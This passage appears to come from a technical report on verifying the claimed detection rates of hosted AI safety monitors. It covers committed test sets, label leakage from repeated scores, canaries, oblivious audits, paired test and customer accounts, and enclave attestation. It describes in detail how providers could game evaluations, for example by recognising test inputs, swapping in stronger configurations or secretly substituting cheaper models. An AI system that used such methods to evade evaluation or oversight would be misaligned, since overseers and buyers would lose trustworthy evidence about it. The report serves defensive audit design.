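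The tester should add a long random string to the file before fingerprinting it. Without the string, an outsider could guess the contents of a simple file and check each guess against the fingerprint. For example, a file containing only the yes-or-no labels for 20 known prompts has about a million possible versions, which a computer could try almost instantly. To reveal only part of the set later, the tester can fingerprint each case separately, with its own random string. Someone else should then choose at random which cases to reveal, because the tester could otherwise show only the well-labelled ones.

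A commitment proves only that the file hasn't changed. The cases may still be too easy or the labels wrong, and the tester may have sent the provider a copy. A dishonest tester could also commit to ten different sets, run them all and reveal only the one with the most convenient result. Publicly registering a single commitment for each test would prevent that.

*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) addresses the related problem that an organisation can claim to have run a blind test when nobody can check. It proposes recording each step on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can quietly rewrite. In its system, one AI model judges another, and the identity of the model under test is revealed only after the blockchain has confirmed a commitment. The record shows the order of the steps, but it can't show whether someone disclosed the identity by other means.

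*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) uses fingerprints to test AI models on sensitive subjects such as bioterrorism. The questions are public but the correct answers appear only as fingerprints, so a developer can check its model's answers without receiving the correct ones. This wouldn't work for a monitor, because the correct answer is always "flag" or "allow", which anyone could find in two guesses, and because the tester needs to hide the questions.

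### When the monitor runs on the provider's own servers

The protocol has a serious weakness when customers reach the monitor over the internet, because the tester must send the cases to the provider's servers, where the provider can read them. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), which presents a system for testing models on private data, says this arrangement depends on trusting the model's owner not to train on the queries. It cites a survey which found that 42% of the research papers reviewed may have leaked test data to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by using services that could learn from what users typed. The survey put the total at about 4.7 million cases from 263 benchmarks.

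The first result can still be sound, because the monitor answers each case before the provider has time to train on it. But the provider may now have a copy of the test set, so a second run would provide much weaker evidence. Separately, a provider that recognises the test could alter the monitor's answers on the spot. There are three main remedies for the problem of reusing the set.

| Remedy | Advantage | Drawback |
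|---|---|---|
| Move the monitor to the tester | The cases stay secret, so the tester can reuse them | The provider has to hand over its monitor, and customers may be using a different version |
| Write a new set for each test | The provider never receives the same case twice | Writing and labelling cost more, and scores from different sets are hard to compare |
| Hide the cases in ordinary traffic | The provider doesn't know which inputs are tests, and the tester reaches the version customers use | Tests are slow, and the provider may suspend the accounts |

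Rewording old cases is not enough to make a new test set. Rajore and colleagues count translations and other transformed copies of test data as contamination. Fomin's results also suggest that a provider that has trained on last year's cases may do well on this year's merely because the same people wrote them in the same style. A tester can reduce this effect by changing authors and sources. To compare two versions of a monitor fairly, the tester should run both on the new set, if the old version is still available.

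A tester who hides cases among ordinary requests can reuse the ones the monitor misses with more confidence than the ones it catches. Each time the monitor flags a hidden case, it may send that case to the provider's reviewers. Missed cases remain among millions of ordinary requests, so the provider is least likely to notice the cases that would be most useful for training. But a set made up only of past misses would understate the monitor's detection rate, so the tester still needs fresh cases to estimate it.

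### How NIST tests face recognition software

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long had developers send it their software for testing. Its face recognition tests cover deciding whether two photos show the same person (1:1) and searching for one face among many (1:N). NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, updated 2025) explains that the institute renamed the programme but kept the existing procedures. The tests run continuously, and a developer can submit to each of the main ones once every four months.

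The programme is still active. Singal covered new 1:1 results in September 2026 (*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*) and reported in October that newcomers to the 1:N test must first reach a minimum accuracy on the 1:1 task (*NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) lists the steps for developers in a related test. They sign an agreement, fit their software to an interface that NIST publishes, run it on a validation package, then encrypt it and send it in. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains that NIST repeats the validation run to confirm that the software produces the same outputs as it did for the developer. The validation images don't necessarily resemble the test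 images, so they give developers little help in tuning. NIST then times the software, runs the full test and publishes a report.

Developers send NIST compiled code without the source code, so NIST can measure the software without learning how it was written. The developers never receive the test photos. The software mustn't contact any server, and if NIST catches it trying, NIST will stop all tests for that organisation and delete its reports. *Still Face 1:1 Verification Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (Grother and Ngan, 2017) also requires the software to give the same output for an image whatever it has processed before, so it can't learn during the test.

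Developers can't hide a bad result either. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test*, a developer can withdraw only before NIST receives its software, and after that NIST publishes all the results under the developer's name. But the agreement doesn't require the software to be commercially available, so a good score may belong to a version that nobody can buy. A customer has to ask the company whether its product is the one NIST tested.

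### What would have to change for a large hosted monitor

A small classifier could go through much the same process as face recognition software, but a monitor that relies on a large hosted model would be harder to fit within that process's hardware limits. The 2017 test plan allowed 12 gigabytes of graphics memory and about a second to process each image. At the usual 16 bits per weight, even a monitor with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes, and the models behind auto mode and Auto-review are probably much larger.

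A laboratory can buy bigger machines, but persuading a company to hand over the weights of a leading commercial model would be harder. As a compromise, the provider could install the monitor on its own machines in a room with no outside connection. The tester would bring the cases, watch the run and wipe or remove the disks afterwards. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes another option, in which both sides put their secrets into an enclave, a sealed part of a computer.

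NIST's validation check would also need to change, because monitors such as auto mode can give different answers to the same case. Instead of requiring identical outputs, a laboratory could run a few hundred public cases several times on both the installed copy and the live service, and check that the error rates agree within the expected variation. Agreement would be some evidence that the installed copy is the one customers use. The published interface would have to carry everything the live monitor receives, such as the user's earlier messages and the agent's proposed commands, because omitting any of it would mean testing a different configuration.

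Another difficulty is that the provider of a hosted monitor can change it at any time without telling anyone, whereas NIST assumes that a face recognition model stays fixed until the developer upgrades it.

### How repeated attempts leak a secret set

A provider can learn about a secret test set just from the scores it receives. Suppose a monitor's true detection rate is 90% and the set contains 300 unsafe cases. Luck typically moves the score by about 1.7 percentage points. A provider that submitted 20 equally good versions and advertised the best score would report about 93% on average if the versions' mistakes were unrelated, and less if they were similar.

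A provider could do much better by deliberately exploiting the scores. For example, a useless monitor could scramble the letters of each prompt and use the result like a coin toss to decide whether to flag it. It would get about 150 of 300 cases right. If the provider submits 100 of these monitors, each with a different scramble, by luck some might get 155 right and others 145. The provider then reverses the answers of every monitor that scored below 150 and builds a final monitor that follows the majority vote.

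The 100 submissions are now right on about 52.3% of the set on average, and their majority vote is right on about 68%. With 300 submissions, the vote would be right on about 79%. The provider has learned a good deal about the secret labels without seeing any of the cases, but the final monitor would still get only 50% on any new set.

Grother and colleagues say that NIST limits submissions partly to slow this kind of tuning. At NIST's limit of one every four months, a developer would need about 33 years to make 100 submissions. An automated service that returned a score within minutes could score 100 submissions in a day.

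A tester can also limit what each score reveals. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a method called Thresholdout, which uses a practice set that the provider may see and a secret set that it may not. The tester compares a new version's scores on the two sets, adding random noise to the comparison. If the scores are close, the tester returns the practice score, which the provider could have worked out for itself. If they differ by more than a chosen margin, the tester returns the secret score with noise added. After returning a fixed number of these secret scores, the tester stops answering altogether.

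Adding noise to the reported scores lets a secret test set be used for longer, but not indefinitely. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes methods for which the number of cases needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so answering 100 times as many questions would take about ten times as many cases. With exact scores, it could take 100 times as many.

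*The Generic Holdout* (2018) suggests a simpler approach, in which the tester reveals only whether the claim passed. A provider that fails repeatedly then has almost nothing to guide its next version. It can still pass by luck, so the test has to be stricter when more attempts are allowed. For a claim of 99% detection with no misses allowed, raising the test set from 299 cases to 528 would permit ten attempts while keeping the chance that a monitor that detects less than 99% ever passes below 5%. The drawback is that an honest provider doesn't find out how close it came to passing.

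### Who paid for the set and who could see it

People may also misunderstand who has access to a private test set. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI later announced a record score for its o3 model, and it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of it.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement or share the problems with anyone else.

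Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most believed only Epoch AI would use their work. Replying to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had no way to check. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open and promised to disclose funding and access in future.

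For the 50 holdout problems, Epoch AI planned to give OpenAI the questions but not the solutions. Withholding only the solutions is reasonable protection for hard mathematics, but it would be nearly useless for testing a monitor, because the provider's staff could read 50 prompts and label most of them correctly in an hour. A tester has to withhold the prompts too, as NIST does with its photos and SecureBio does with the tasks it shares with nobody. The published report should also identify who paid for the set, who owns it and who has seen any of it. The promise not to train on the set should be in writing.

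### Storing dangerous test content

Some test sets also need to stay secret for public safety. A test set for a monitor that reads an AI system's answers may contain real instructions for causing harm. Publishing the attacks that the monitor missed would also show attackers which ones work.

The tester therefore can't always reveal the whole set at the end. It could publish the harmless and low-risk cases and let vetted reviewers check the labels on a random sample of the rest, including cases the monitor caught and cases it missed. The tester could give the provider the missed cases first, so the provider has time to fix them.

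Some test material can't legally be shared with developers, so they have to send their software to the party that holds it. NIST's tests, for example, have included faces in images of child exploitation, which are illegal to possess in most jurisdictions. Grother and colleagues say that NIST can't give developers examples, and instead describe in words what makes the faces hard to recognise, such as unusual angles and partly hidden features.

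EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, and the privacy software organisation OpenMined tried a similar arrangement with text. EleutherAI held more than 200,000 documents, including a private collection from UK AISI with sensitive information about biological agents. An outside evaluator wrote a search program using mock data. EleutherAI reviewed the program, ran it on the real documents, inspected about 60 that the program flagged, and released only a summary. The program found 79% of the relevant documents on a common soil bacterium and about 60% of those on two viruses.

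The evaluator never had to handle the sensitive documents, but had to trust EleutherAI to run the program as written on the promised data. EleutherAI and OpenMined left proving this to future work. A provider that sent its monitor to a tester and received only a score would have to trust the tester in the same way, although a commitment to the test set would let a vetted reviewer check the file later. If the provider hosts the monitor instead, every dangerous test case passes through its servers and may remain in its logs, however carefully the tester stores the test set.

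## Providers that behave differently when they are being tested

A test result is useful to a buyer only if the provider runs the same monitor, in the same way, for the tester as for its customers. A provider that wants a better result can alter its answers to inputs that it knows or guesses are test cases. If it knows who the tester is, it can instead give that tester a better configuration than customers get, without having to identify the test inputs.

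### A better version for the laboratory

The clearest documented case comes from antivirus software, which, like a safety monitor, has to flag dangerous items without raising too many false alarms. On 30 April 2015, three European testing laboratories accused the Chinese company Qihoo 360 of submitting products that behaved very differently from the ones its customers used. According to their joint statement, *AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*, every copy submitted for testing had a detection engine from Bitdefender switched on and Qihoo's own QVM engine switched off. As far as the laboratories could determine, the versions generally available in Qihoo's main markets had the opposite settings, which they said would give considerably less protection and probably more false alarms. The laboratories withdrew all the certifications and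 rankings they had given Qihoo that year.

After several requests, Qihoo confirmed to the laboratories that the two configurations differed, but it denied cheating. According to South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*, the company said it had declared the configuration on submission and had used the outside engine "to satisfy lab conditions". It also said that its own engine suited customers with less powerful phones. Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences* reported that Qihoo also said all Chinese antivirus companies adjust their software for Western laboratories. Qihoo then stopped taking part in the tests. Both sides agree that the laboratories had tested a configuration that most customers didn't have.

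Computerworld's *Antivirus test labs call Chinese security company cheat* explains that the laboratories got the software from Qihoo because it wasn't widely available outside China. Downloading it themselves might not have helped, since some copies with the Bitdefender engine switched on came from parts of Qihoo's websites that looked public. A tester needs to get the product the way an ordinary customer in the main market does.

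The laboratories could examine Qihoo's files afterwards, but the provider of a hosted monitor can change the settings for a single account and leave the tester with nothing to examine. If the provider makes the threshold stricter, the tester can catch this by measuring false alarms in the same run. But the provider could instead give the tester a better and more expensive model, which could raise the detection rate without adding false alarms.

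### Recognising the test

Within a week the laboratories had caught another Chinese company, Tencent. The Register (2015) reported that Tencent's products contained optimisations designed to raise their scores in AV-TEST's performance test, which measures how much a product slows down a computer. *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests* (iTnews) reported that Tencent's performance fell significantly when testers renamed their tools. Virus Bulletin said that the optimisations did little for normal users and could weaken their protection.

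These optimisations were in all recent public versions of Tencent's products, so comparing the tested copy with the shipped copy would have shown no difference. A monitor could have the same flaw if it recognised the wording of a public test set, whichever account sent it. To check for this, a tester can change details that shouldn't matter, such as file names or the standard opening of a prompt, and see whether the detection rate drops.

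Meta's treatment of its Ad Library is harder to judge. The library is a public database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and Japanese regulators were searching it to check how well Meta was dealing with scams. A Reuters investigation based on internal documents, republished by Carrier Management (2025), describes how Meta responded. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scam ads. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the apparent scams to make such content "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. By the end of the campaign, they had gone four days without finding any. Meta later compiled lists of likely regulator searches for other countries. It also made its systems recheck every ad that appeared in a new search, so a regulator's search could trigger extra enforcement.

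Meta's spokesman replied that this was not misleading, since the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platforms. That is true of the ads Meta deleted, but the searches no longer gave regulators a fair sample of the remaining ads, because Meta had cleaned up the results it expected them to look at.

A monitor provider could do something similar by correcting its monitor's errors only on cases that testers are known to use. Customers who sent the same inputs would get the same answers as the testers, so only new cases would expose the problem.

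### Catching altered answers with canaries

A provider may need to alter very few answers to meet its claim. Suppose a test contains 400 unsafe cases, and the provider claims 95% detection when the true rate is 90%. The monitor misses 40 cases, and the provider has to turn only 20 of those misses into catches. Reading the answers wouldn't reveal the change, because every altered answer is correct.

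Canaries, test cases whose true answer from the deployed monitor the tester already knows, can reveal it. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the probability that at least one canary exposes the manipulation:

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

Here n is the number of cases, m is the number of altered answers, k is the number of canaries, and q is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a canary and so treats it like any other case.

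With q at 0.8 and five canaries drawn at random from the 400 cases, qm/n is 0.8 × 20/400, or 0.04. The probability of catching the provider is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. This is low because the monitor already catches 360 of the 400 cases, and the provider has no reason to alter those answers. If the tester instead draws all five canaries from the 40 cases the deployed monitor is known to miss, n becomes 40, qm/n becomes 0.4, and the probability rises to 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Reaching 95% would take six known misses, compared with 74 canaries drawn at random.

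Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the known answers either from people who label the cases or from the provider's public service. Only the public service works for checking a detection rate, because people would label an unsafe case as unsafe and the provider's altered answer would agree with them. The tester must first send unsafe cases through an ordinary customer account and note which ones the monitor misses. If the true detection rate is 90%, about 50 cases should yield five misses.

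This means the provider has already received every canary once and may still have it in its logs. A careful provider could search the logs and leave alone any case it had previously answered for someone else. If that reduced q from 0.8 to 0.2, five known misses would expose the manipulation only 41% of the time.

Honest providers' monitors also change their answers between runs, as auto mode did, so one changed canary is weak evidence of dishonesty. The tester should run each candidate several times beforehand and keep only those the monitor misses every time. Even then, if each canary had a 5% chance of changing by itself, at least one of five would change in 23% of tests of an honest provider. If the tester instead used ten canaries and required at least three to change, they would wrongly accuse an honest provider about 1% of the time and still catch the dishonest one in this example more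 than 80% of the time.

Canaries can also detect a provider that supplies a better configuration for testing, because the better monitor would catch some of the cases that the deployed monitor is known to miss. They can't show which of the two tricks the provider used. Testers would need different canaries, made up of harmless cases that the deployed monitor wrongly flags, to detect a provider that lowered its false alarm rate for the test.

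### Hiding which answers the tester reads

Godinot and colleagues' main proposal, from August 2026, is an *oblivious audit*, in which the provider never learns which of its answers the tester reads. It has four steps:

1. The provider and the tester agree on a large pool of cases.
2. The provider runs its model on the whole pool and sends the tester a commitment to the finished table of answers, so that it can't change them later.
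3. The tester picks a random part of the pool, adds its canaries, and retrieves only those answers.
4. The tester calculates the result and checks the canaries against their known answers.

The third step relies on *private information retrieval*, a way to look up an entry in a database without the owner learning which one. In simplified form, the tester sends a list of encrypted numbers, with a 1 in the position of the answer it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The provider multiplies each answer by the number in its position and adds up the results, which gives the answer the tester wants in encrypted form. The provider can do this calculation without learning where the 1 is, and only the tester can decrypt the result.

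With a 128-kilobyte table, which has room for about a million yes-or-no answers, each lookup took about a millisecond. The tester learns no more answers than in an ordinary test, so the provider reveals no extra information about its model. Running the model itself on encrypted inputs would be more secure and would avoid showing the provider any pool, but it is much slower and often requires changes to the model.

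Godinot and colleagues designed their method for fairness audits, which compare how often a model gives a favourable answer to two groups of people. They trained models on three public datasets, covering credit card defaults, US criminal defendants and hate speech on Twitter. They assumed that a hypothetical dishonest provider wanted to hide half of the gap between two groups, and calculated how many answers it would have to alter and how likely canaries were to expose it. In each case, the pool was twice the size of the test set and q was 0.8. The table gives three of the seven comparisons.

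| Data and groups compared | Altered answers, ordinary audit | Altered answers, oblivious audit | Caught with 50 canaries, ordinary | Caught with 50 canaries, oblivious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Criminal defendants, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

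The oblivious audit roughly doubled the chance of catching the provider in most settings. In the formula, that chance depends on the share of answers altered, not the number, so a larger pool doesn't raise it by itself. The share rises because a provider that doesn't know which answers the tester will read needs a safety margin in case the random sample is unlucky. In all seven comparisons, this margin was so large that the provider had to try to remove the whole gap instead of half of it. The doubling therefore comes partly from how Godinot and colleagues set up the comparison, and other audits could gain more or less.

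The method was weak for the hate speech data, where the smaller group made up only 8% of the pool and the gap was under one percentage point. A provider could hide half of that gap by altering a handful of answers, so even 50 canaries would almost never include an altered one.

### What changes for a detection rate

Godinot and colleagues say their method extends to other measures, including true positive rates (detection rates). Only the unsafe cases in the pool count towards a detection rate. If they are a small share of the pool, the provider has few answers to alter, and canaries drawn from the whole pool will rarely reveal the changes, as with the hate speech data. A tester should therefore fill the pool mostly with unsafe cases, or again choose canaries from known misses.

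Hiding the sample would also help less than it did in the fairness audits. Suppose the pool contains 2,000 unsafe cases, the true detection rate is still 90%, and the tester reads 400 answers at random. To have a 95% chance of showing at least 95% detection, the provider would need to raise the rate across the pool to about 96.3%. It would have to alter about 126 answers, or 6.3% of the pool, compared with 5% when it knew the 400 cases. The chance of catching it would rise from 18% to about 23% with five random canaries, and from 92% to about 97% with five known misses, so choosing better canaries helps far more than hiding the sample.

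The provider also sees every case in the pool, including those whose answers the tester never retrieves, so the pool is unsuitable as a secret, reusable test set. The tester can limit its losses by labelling only the cases whose answers it retrieves.

A more serious gap is that an oblivious audit does not by itself prevent a provider from using a better configuration for the test than customers get. A company in Qihoo's position could run the entire pool through its stronger engine and commit to those answers. Hiding the sample would not prevent this, because the provider wouldn't need to know which cases counted.

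### Tests for a substituted model

A closely related problem arises when a company sells access to a named AI model but secretly uses a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a company could evade detection. The company could compare incoming prompts with known benchmarks, then send matches to the genuine model and everything else to the substitute. It could also use the substitute for only a random share of requests, and reduce that share when it noticed signs of an audit, such as repeated prompts.

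Simple checks fail easily. Asking a model for its name is unreliable because the company can instruct it to give a different one. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell a model's writing from that of a compressed version, which is cheaper to run. The classifiers were between about 49% and 52% accurate, no better than guessing.

Better tests compare the service with a trusted copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each prompt to the service once and to the trusted copy many times. It scores every response by how likely the genuine model is to produce those words, then ranks the service's response among the copy's. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so clustered ranks are evidence that the company has substituted a different model. The test is hard for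 the company to recognise because the prompts look ordinary and the service never receives the same one twice.

Honest companies run the same model with different settings, so a service's responses can differ from the trusted copy's without any cheating. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore first adjusts for any shift that affects all the responses, which usually comes from settings, and then counts individual responses that remain very unlikely under the claimed model. In tests on 26 services that appeared to be honest, it wrongly flagged each one at most 6.9% of the time.

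In 13 of 16 settings, API-TAIL had at least a 69% chance of detecting a substitute that answered 10% of 200 requests. Two older tests, including Zhu and colleagues', detected nothing on short responses once Mei and colleagues had adjusted them to tolerate the same honest differences. But in one setting, API-TAIL almost never detected the previous release of the same model, even when that release answered a quarter of the requests. This weakness is worrying for a monitor because an old version would be a convenient substitute.

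Most of these tests need the model's weights, which a closed monitor's provider doesn't share. They also need text to analyse, but many monitors return only "flag" or "allow". They could work for an openly available monitor, such as Llama Guard, that another company hosts. Some closed monitors, such as Auto-review, return text, but outsiders still have no trusted copy of the monitor to compare it against.

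*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) shows that testers can detect a substituted model without access to weights by comparing the suspect service with a trusted one. The method, IRIS, prompts both services for random numbers or strings and looks for differences in the patterns in their answers. On model pairs that were distinct enough to test, IRIS detected a substitute handling 30% of requests 85% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. A monitor won't produce random numbers on request, but testers can still use one live service as the reference for another.

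### Comparing a test account with a customer account

The best available reference for a closed monitor is usually the service that ordinary customers get. A tester can send the same cases through its official test account and through a customer account that the provider doesn't connect with the test, then compare the answers. The comparison can reveal whether the provider altered answers or used a better configuration for the test account.

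In the example with 20 altered answers, sending all 400 cases through both accounts would produce 20 disagreements, all of them cases that only the test account caught. The monitor's own inconsistency might add 12 disagreements in each direction, making the split 32 to 12. Two identical monitors would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. A comparison of only 100 cases could easily be inconclusive. The tester would expect about five disagreements due to cheating, and even if all five were in the same direction, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time.

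If the official test comes before the customer run, the provider can save the test cases and give the same improved answers to anyone who sends them later. The customer run should therefore come first, or both should run over the same period with different cases going first in each. The provider may still find matching inputs in its logs, but if it then answers the official test honestly, that is what the tester wants.

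A test account is convincing only if it looks like an ordinary customer's. An account that opens a week before the test, sends 400 dangerous prompts in an hour and does nothing else would be easy to spot. Testers do better to use an existing customer's account, with that customer's agreement, and spread the test cases among its normal requests. The provider might suspend the account for sending harmful content, and asking the provider for permission would reveal which account it was. A contract can solve this by allowing a set number of unannounced test accounts and naming a neutral party who knows which ones they are. That party can also confirm what the accounts sent and received if the provider disputes the result.

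A monitor can behave differently on two accounts for innocent reasons. Customers may choose their own thresholds, and a provider may use different versions for different regions or price plans. IRIS found differences in 14 of 15 comparisons between companies hosting the same model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute these to compression and to differences in the software that runs the model. A tester should compare the test account with several customer accounts, matching their settings as closely as possible. If the customer accounts differ from each other as much as they differ from the test account, the provider probably isn't giving the tester special treatment.

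### Partial substitution and honest version changes

A provider could also run the tested monitor on most customer requests and a cheaper one on the rest. Suppose the tested monitor detects 90% of unsafe cases and the cheaper one detects 60%. If the cheaper monitor handles a quarter of customer requests, the detection rate for customers is 82.5%. Over 400 unsafe cases, a tester would see about 30 fewer detections on the customer account than on the test account, which is enough to notice. If the cheaper monitor handled only 5% of requests, the difference would be about six detections, which the tester couldn't distinguish from ordinary inconsistency.

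Sending a random 5% of requests to the cheaper monitor would also do little harm on average, lowering the detection rate by 1.5 percentage points. But the provider might choose which requests to send. If it sent all the traffic from a few small customers, or everything that arrives during a busy hour, the detection rate for those requests would be 60%. The tester should therefore spread its cases across accounts and times of day, and look at the results separately for each.

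Repeating a case can expose random substitution more efficiently. If the full monitor always catches a case that the cheaper one always misses, a customer who sends it ten times has a 94% chance of seeing at least one miss when the cheaper monitor handles a quarter of requests. If the cheaper monitor handles only 5%, the customer would need about 60 attempts for the same chance. But Cai and colleagues list repeated prompts as a sign of an audit, so it is safer to use many different cases of this kind and send each only once or twice from any account.

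An honest provider that improves its monitor between the customer run and the official test can look like it is cheating, because the monitor will catch some cases it missed before. To check, the tester can send the canaries through the customer account again after the test, along with some new cases of the same kind.

| Customer account after the test | Most likely explanation | What to do next |
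|---|---|---|
| Still misses the canaries that the test account caught | Altered answers, a better configuration for the tester, or an update that customers don't have yet | Ask for the version history and check again in a few weeks |
| Catches the canaries and similar new cases | A real update | Report the result for the new version only |
| Catches the canaries but misses similar new cases | The provider has fixed the cases it recognised | Discard the old cases and test with new ones |
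| Gives different answers on different customer accounts | Different settings, a gradual update or partial substitution | Match the settings and repeat at different times |

Providers often release updates gradually, so a difference that disappears within a few weeks is weak evidence of cheating. The evidence is much stronger if the difference lasts for months while the provider says that both accounts use the same version.

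Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one, because it applies only to the accounts, times and cases that the tester tried. To show that the deployed version is the one that was tested, the provider would need to supply attestation, a signed statement of which program produced each answer.

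## Proof by sealed hardware and by cryptography

With canaries and paired accounts, a tester can only infer from a monitor's answers which version the provider ran. Two other methods are meant to prove it. In one, the monitor runs inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer, and the chip signs a statement of what ran there. In the other, the provider supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a particular model gave a particular answer without revealing anything else about the model.

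Both methods are meant to tie a test result to one exact monitor and one exact set of cases, without the provider revealing how its monitor works. An enclave can also keep the cases secret from the provider. A company in Qihoo's position could still run a stronger engine for the laboratory, but the result would include that engine's fingerprint, and customers could check whether their own copy had the same one. An oblivious audit doesn't allow customers to make that check.

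In *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) distinguish three things a provider might prove. Verifiable training shows that a model came from a stated training procedure and dataset. Verifiable testing shows that a published score comes from a stated model and test set. Verifiable inference shows that a particular answer came from a stated model. A buyer relying on a detection rate needs both verifiable testing and verifiable inference, because the score is of little use if it belongs to a different monitor from the one the buyer is using.

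The methods differ mainly in what the buyer has to trust. An enclave requires trust in the chip and the company that made it. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematical assumptions instead, but producing one takes far more computing.

### Running the test inside an enclave

An enclave depends on a secret key that the chip's maker builds into the chip and that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to extract. When the enclave starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software loaded into the enclave and signs the fingerprint with that key. Anyone who trusts the maker can then check from a distance which program is running, a process called remote attestation. The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory, so the owner should see only scrambled data.

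Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, built a prototype of this kind on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Applied to a monitor, their protocol would work as follows:

1. The tester agrees the test code and cases with a regulator.
2. The enclave starts from a public software image and creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a statement covering the image and the public key.
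3. The provider and the tester each check this statement. The provider then encrypts its monitor, and the tester encrypts the test code and cases, so that only this enclave can read them.
4. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's files can interfere with the signing, and releases one combined result.
5. The chip signs a statement linking that result to the fingerprints of the monitor, the test code and the cases. The enclave publishes it in a public log.
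6. To serve customers, the provider loads its monitor into a new enclave, which compares the monitor's fingerprint with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer then comes with a signed statement that links the input, the answer, the monitor and the test result.

The last step connects the tested monitor to the deployed one. A customer who gets a bad answer can give the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the test missed something.

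The weights can stay secret, but the enclave's own software has to be public, because a signed fingerprint of an unknown program proves very little. Schnabl and colleagues therefore propose publishing the software image and its build instructions, so that anyone can rebuild the image and compare fingerprints.

This arrangement would solve a problem with testing hosted monitors, since the test cases never reach a machine where the provider can read them. The tester still has to limit the number of attempts, because repeated scores can reveal the labels. The provider can't read the test code either, so a dishonest tester could write code that copies part of the monitor's weights into the result. A strict limit on the result's size would help, and four counts are enough to calculate a detection rate and a false alarm rate.

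The prototype also shows how hardware limits can lead to testing a different version from the one deployed. Nitro's memory was too small for the full Llama 3.1 8B model, so Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed copy. Their protocol can compress a model inside an enclave and sign a statement that the small version came from the large one. They suggest that a provider could then deploy the full model and treat the compressed model's results as a valid approximation. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full one, although the two produced toxic replies at similar rates (2.4% and 2.6%). Compression could change a monitor's decision on any case near the threshold, so a buyer should ask for a test of the version it will actually use.

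### What enclaves cost

Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the enclave with ordinary hardware.

| Hardware | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics chip, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

By the prices in the paper's table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. Using the enclave roughly doubled the price, because it needed a larger machine to get the same processing power. Most of the remaining gap comes from using an ordinary processor for work that suits a graphics chip. The paper gives the overall cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but that figure leaves out the enclave.

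Even so, a single test is cheap. If the monitor misses none, 299 unsafe cases are enough to support a claim of 99% detection. At about 1,000 tokens per case and $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, the test would cost about $17 and take one machine nearly two days. Running every live decision this way would be much harder to justify, and far too slow for a monitor that must allow or block actions within seconds.

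Some newer graphics chips, such as NVIDIA's H100, support enclaves themselves. Schnabl and colleagues guess that a finished system using them would cost about five times as much as ordinary computing, or $0.60 per 100,000 tokens at their prices. They didn't build one, and the guess may be too pessimistic, since Peng and colleagues rate the running cost of enclaves in general as low. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues noted that these chips couldn't yet share one model within an enclave, which ruled out models too large for a single chip. Providers that use other hardware may not have this option. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that this kind of attestation doesn't extend to TPUs or Trainium, the AI chips that Google and Amazon design.

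### Attacks on enclaves

Enclaves are meant to protect data even from the machine's owner, but recent attacks suggest that they do this poorly when the attacker can open the case. Schnabl and colleagues cite BadRAM (2025), in which researchers bypassed the memory protection in AMD's enclaves by tampering with a memory module so that it misreported its size to the processor. AMD responded with firmware updates.

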